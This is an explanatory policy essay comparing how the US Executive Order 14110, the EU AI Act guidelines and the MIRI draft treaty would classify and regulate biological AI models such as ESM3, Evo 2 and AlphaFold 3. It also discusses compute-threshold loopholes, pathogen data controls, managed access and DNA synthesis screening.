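Governments have already tried setting different rules for different kinds of model. A 2023 US executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models than for others, and 2025 EU guidelines combine a compute threshold with a test of what a model can produce. Both help determine which developers must give a regulator information or take precautions, and neither banned any training run. The MIRI draft bans large runs but lets officials exempt some uses. In all three, the main difficulty is deciding what kind of model a developer has built.

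### A lower threshold for biology in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain.

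The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but the section that sets it includes no reason for the figure. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Commerce Department defined better conditions. The government chose the biological threshold before it had the evidence from two studies that the same order commissioned. One was a government report on which types of model might pose biological and similar risks, and the other was a National Academies study of models trained on biological data.

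The most likely explanation is the size of the models that existed at the time. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the order was meant to capture future developments. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, and one biological model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, seemed to have passed 10^23, at about six times the threshold. Epoch AI counted more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of that threshold. Setting a threshold near the training compute of the largest existing models is a sensible way to get early notice of the next generation, but it isn't evidence that biological models become dangerous at 10^23 FLOP.

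*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) shows that the threshold tracked capability poorly. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train and exceeded the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/470 of the threshold. Rivera thinks designing proteins could create greater hazards than predicting their structures. On ProteinGym, GEMME, a simple model with a handful of parameters, ranked tenth of 72 and beat some much larger protein language models.

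Even AlphaFold 3 may not have fallen under the biological compute threshold, because structure predictors learn largely from three-dimensional shapes and the order mentioned only sequences. The order also defined the models it was concerned with as having at least tens of billions of parameters, and it is unclear whether this would have excluded ESM C, which has six billion parameters but exceeded the biological threshold. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concluded that biological models would get more oversight than general-purpose ones, but this was true only between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, and most biological tools were below that range.

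In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules that kept the general threshold but left the biological one to "a separate survey" (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and no federal compute threshold for biological models seems to have replaced it.

Rivera would base any new requirements on dangerous capabilities instead of compute. But the LessWrong post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that researchers still lack basic measurements of what biological models can do.

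### The European language test and ESM3

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

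The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the rule of thumb for transformers, that amount of data would be about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singled out language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason.

Training compute alone is therefore not enough for a model to count. The guidelines give examples of models that were trained with 10^24 FLOP but fall outside the definition, such as one that only plays chess or video games and one that only models weather or physical systems. Even a model that produces text falls outside if it can only transcribe speech. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the usual test can still count if it shows significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks well.

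Training the largest version of ESM3 took ten times the compute threshold in the Commission's test, but the model generates proteins, not text. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the model could still meet the test's language condition. The guidelines don't say that the language must be human, and ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids whose combinations carry meaning.

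Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission meant human language, since its reasons for the condition concern communication and reasoning. They add that ESM3 closely resembles the models of "physical systems" that the guidelines exclude. Their reading is more convincing, because if any meaningful sequence of symbols were a language, chess notation would be one too, and the guidelines exclude chess models.

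Hopkins's other argument, that ESM3 is general enough to qualify as an exception, is stronger because the model can do many different tasks in protein science. Qureshi and colleagues also cite an explanatory passage in the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. But neither the Act nor the guidelines settles whether a model that does a wide range of tasks within one science counts as general. Hopkins would go further and count narrow biological tools as general if their output is useful to other tools. That rule would probably cover most narrow biological tools, including many that pose little risk.

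The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would first have to decide whether ESM3 is one.

Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines, which might include a test of generality within a specialised field. They also suggest amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on general-purpose status, and putting biological models on the EU's export control list.

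Even without the language condition, the Commission's threshold would not cover the smallest version of ESM3, which is the easiest to misuse. Qureshi and colleagues focus on this version because anyone can download it. Training it took at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold. Only the largest version clearly exceeds the threshold, and its developer already keeps it behind safety filters.

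The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Commission can enforce the general-purpose rules with fines from August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. ESM3 came out in 2024, so its developer would probably have until August 2027 even if the Commission decided that the rules apply to ESM3. In 2026, Qureshi and colleagues still found that ESM3 was not meaningfully regulated.

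### Exemptions in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows the technical body to exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activities that its head considers safe. An exempt training run could exceed the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and one between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could get approval by default. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

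Anyone training a new model the size of Evo 2 or the largest ESM3 would need such an exemption. They could argue that the model is medical technology, since researchers use protein design to develop drugs and vaccines. But the draft doesn't define medical technology or limit the compute of an exempt run. It also exempts activities, whereas a finished protein model can serve many purposes its developer never intended.

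The meaning of "safe" is also unclear here. Scher and colleagues list biological weapons among the dangers of AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. An official concerned only with superintelligence could approve a protein model because it will never be superintelligent, even if biosecurity experts would refuse it. A more cautious official could refuse every large biological model, including the useful ones. Decisions would be more predictable if each exemption required a separate judgement about misuse and had an upper compute limit.

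The exemptions can only loosen the rules. The technical body may change the thresholds, but Article IV doesn't provide for a lower threshold in a particular domain, like the one in the US order. Exemptions could therefore stop the cap from being too strict for large biological models, but they wouldn't restrict small, dangerous ones.

Many developers wouldn't need an exemption, because they could adapt a model that already exists. The draft treats any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. The researchers who adapted ESM-2 to antibodies used about 12 billion tokens. Training the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 on that many would take

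6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^10) ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP

which is below even the monitoring threshold.

### What makes a model biological

The US order sorted models by their training data, the EU guidelines sort them by what they can do, and the MIRI exemptions depend on the model's purpose. A developer can easily misstate that purpose. Training data are easier to check, but a rule based on them needs a clear definition of "primarily biological".

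Epoch AI takes "primarily" to mean a majority of the training data. By that standard, the order's biological threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its training data included large protein and gene databases but was mostly text.

A much larger model could have done the same. Epoch AI points out that a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, which could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. At an average of 300 amino acids each, these would come to 2.1 trillion tokens, or 21% of the data. The developer would have used about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train on proteins, 21 times the biological threshold and twice the training compute of the largest ESM3, without having to report anything.

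The biological share of the training data also depends on how the data are split into tokens. Suppose a developer has three trillion letters of DNA and one trillion tokens of text. With one token per letter, 75% of the tokens are biological. If the developer instead uses six letters per token, the DNA becomes half a trillion tokens, or 33% of the total, and a model trained on the same data is no longer "primarily" biological.

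A better threshold would count only the compute spent on biological data. If biological tokens make up a share s of the training data and the run takes C FLOP, that amount is roughly s × C, and adding text wouldn't reduce it. Under a majority rule, a developer planning a protein run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP could avoid the biological threshold by adding slightly more text than protein data, which would roughly double the compute.

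A higher limit for biological models would again let developers hide text training in a "protein" model. If an exemption raised the cap to 10^25 FLOP for any model that used most of its training compute on biological data, a developer could use nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP on text, almost five times the general limit of 10^24 FLOP. Capping text and other general data at 10^24 FLOP, with a separate allowance for biological sequences, would prevent this. Some material, such as research papers about proteins, would still be hard to classify. Separate counts would also miss any ability that comes from combining the two kinds of data.

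Even specialists don't clearly separate biological models from general ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* has a "general-purpose" category, about 13% of its database, that contains both leading language models and biological models such as ESM3 and Evo 2. That grouping makes sense for a catalogue, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide which threshold applies.

Separate thresholds for different domains also require someone to check what data a model was trained on. The US order didn't include training data in what companies had to report, so the government would have relied largely on companies' own claims about it. In the EU, developers must publish a summary of their training data, but only if their model counts as general-purpose, and whether ESM3 does is disputed.

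The MIRI draft is much stricter, because the technical body can refuse a monitored run if the developer withholds any of the data. Inspectors could measure the biological share of the data themselves, since software easily recognises ordinary protein and DNA sequences. A determined developer could still disguise these sequences by recoding them before an inspection, and nobody would check the data for smaller, unmonitored runs.

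### One mixed model under three rules

Suppose a developer spends 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on a model that can answer scientific questions and propose new proteins. Its training data are 40% protein and DNA sequences and 60% scientific text, so about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP go to training on the sequences. The table compares this model with two variants trained with the same total compute.

| Model | US order, before its revocation | EU guidelines | MIRI draft |
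|---|---|---|---|
| 40% biological data, writes text | No report | General-purpose | Banned unless exempt |
| 60% biological data, writes text | Report | General-purpose | Banned unless exempt |
| Only biological data, no text | Report | Probably outside | Banned unless exempt |

The US order would clearly have covered the model trained only on biological data, but the EU rules probably don't. The order would not have covered the 40% model, even though its biological compute was nearly five times the threshold. In the EU, that model counts as general-purpose because it generates text, regardless of its protein data. Its developer would have to provide the Commission with documentation and a copyright policy, but would have to assess biological risks only if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. The Commission could do that fairly easily because the model already counts as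 general-purpose.

The MIRI draft treats all three the same until a developer applies for an exemption. The 40% model would be a hard case. Its developer could call it a medical research tool, but it also reasons about science in ordinary language, which is close to what the draft is meant to stop. A developer who cut the run by a quarter, to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, would need only the inspectors' approval, not an exemption.

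### Limits on sensitive data

Controls that don't depend on compute avoid some of these problems, because they can apply to models of any size. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels by how much they could help a model learn dangerous abilities. The lowest level contains the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers measurements of changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

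At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing facility. They would run their software there instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. For the most hazardous data, the facility would also keep the parameters of any model trained there.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Rivera reports that this did little harm to the general performance of ESM3 or of Evo 2's predecessor, Evo, so it may not hinder other research much. But when Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it regained some of the missing ability. Leaving data out of an openly released model's training therefore helps only while the data are hard to get elsewhere.

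The proposal's main weakness is that it covers only newly created data, while existing virus sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave matter more than sequences alone, but they acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences. If sequences turn out to be enough to predict how viruses behave, they would have to revise the scheme. Algorithms that learn the same thing from fewer examples could also weaken it, because they would make even a small data leak more useful.

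Restrictions would also slow some work on vaccines and treatments, which depends on the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, and would give scientists guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. They think other countries with major laboratories would have to adopt similar rules. These measures were all still proposals in 2026.

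### Managed access and DNA screening

Developers can also keep control of the finished model through managed access, in which users send requests to the developer's server and never receive the parameters. The developer can check users' identities, refuse dangerous requests and prevent further training, as EvolutionaryScale can with the larger versions of ESM3.

Rivera considers this excessive for most current biological tools, partly because experts haven't agreed on which threats it should prevent. Most academic groups couldn't afford to run such a service, and many researchers need the parameters to adapt a model to their own work. For future tools that prove dangerous, Rivera suggests that US national laboratories host them and give different users different levels of access.

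Other groups can also rebuild a restricted model. Researchers built OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, scientists complained in an open letter that people would waste effort recreating it. A compute cap could help reveal such attempts, but only for larger models. Repeating AlphaFold 3's training would exceed the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, so inspectors would see the attempt. Repeating RFdiffusion's training would take about a fiftieth of that threshold.

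Managed access to biological models is still largely voluntary. The US order only required reports, and it is no longer in force. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks could lead a developer to restrict access, but it doesn't clearly apply to models like ESM3.

Some protein designers argue that a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, so it is better to intervene when people order DNA. DNA suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the design came from a small model, a large one or no AI at all, so they also apply to designs from the small tools that a compute cap misses.

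Screening against a list of known dangerous sequences could miss an AI-designed sequence, which may resemble none of them. Rivera wants the US government to fund research on predicting what an unfamiliar protein does and to develop screening standards for AI-generated sequences. Any rules would also have to cover commercial benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA themselves.

Executive Order 14110 told US agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy DNA only from suppliers that follow a government screening framework. Privately funded buyers could still use other suppliers. After that order was revoked, Executive Order 14292 called for a revised framework, which the White House science office was still working on in September 2025. Rivera urged Congress to put an agency or independent body in charge of screening policy and of voluntary tests in which experts try to get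 dangerous orders past the checks.
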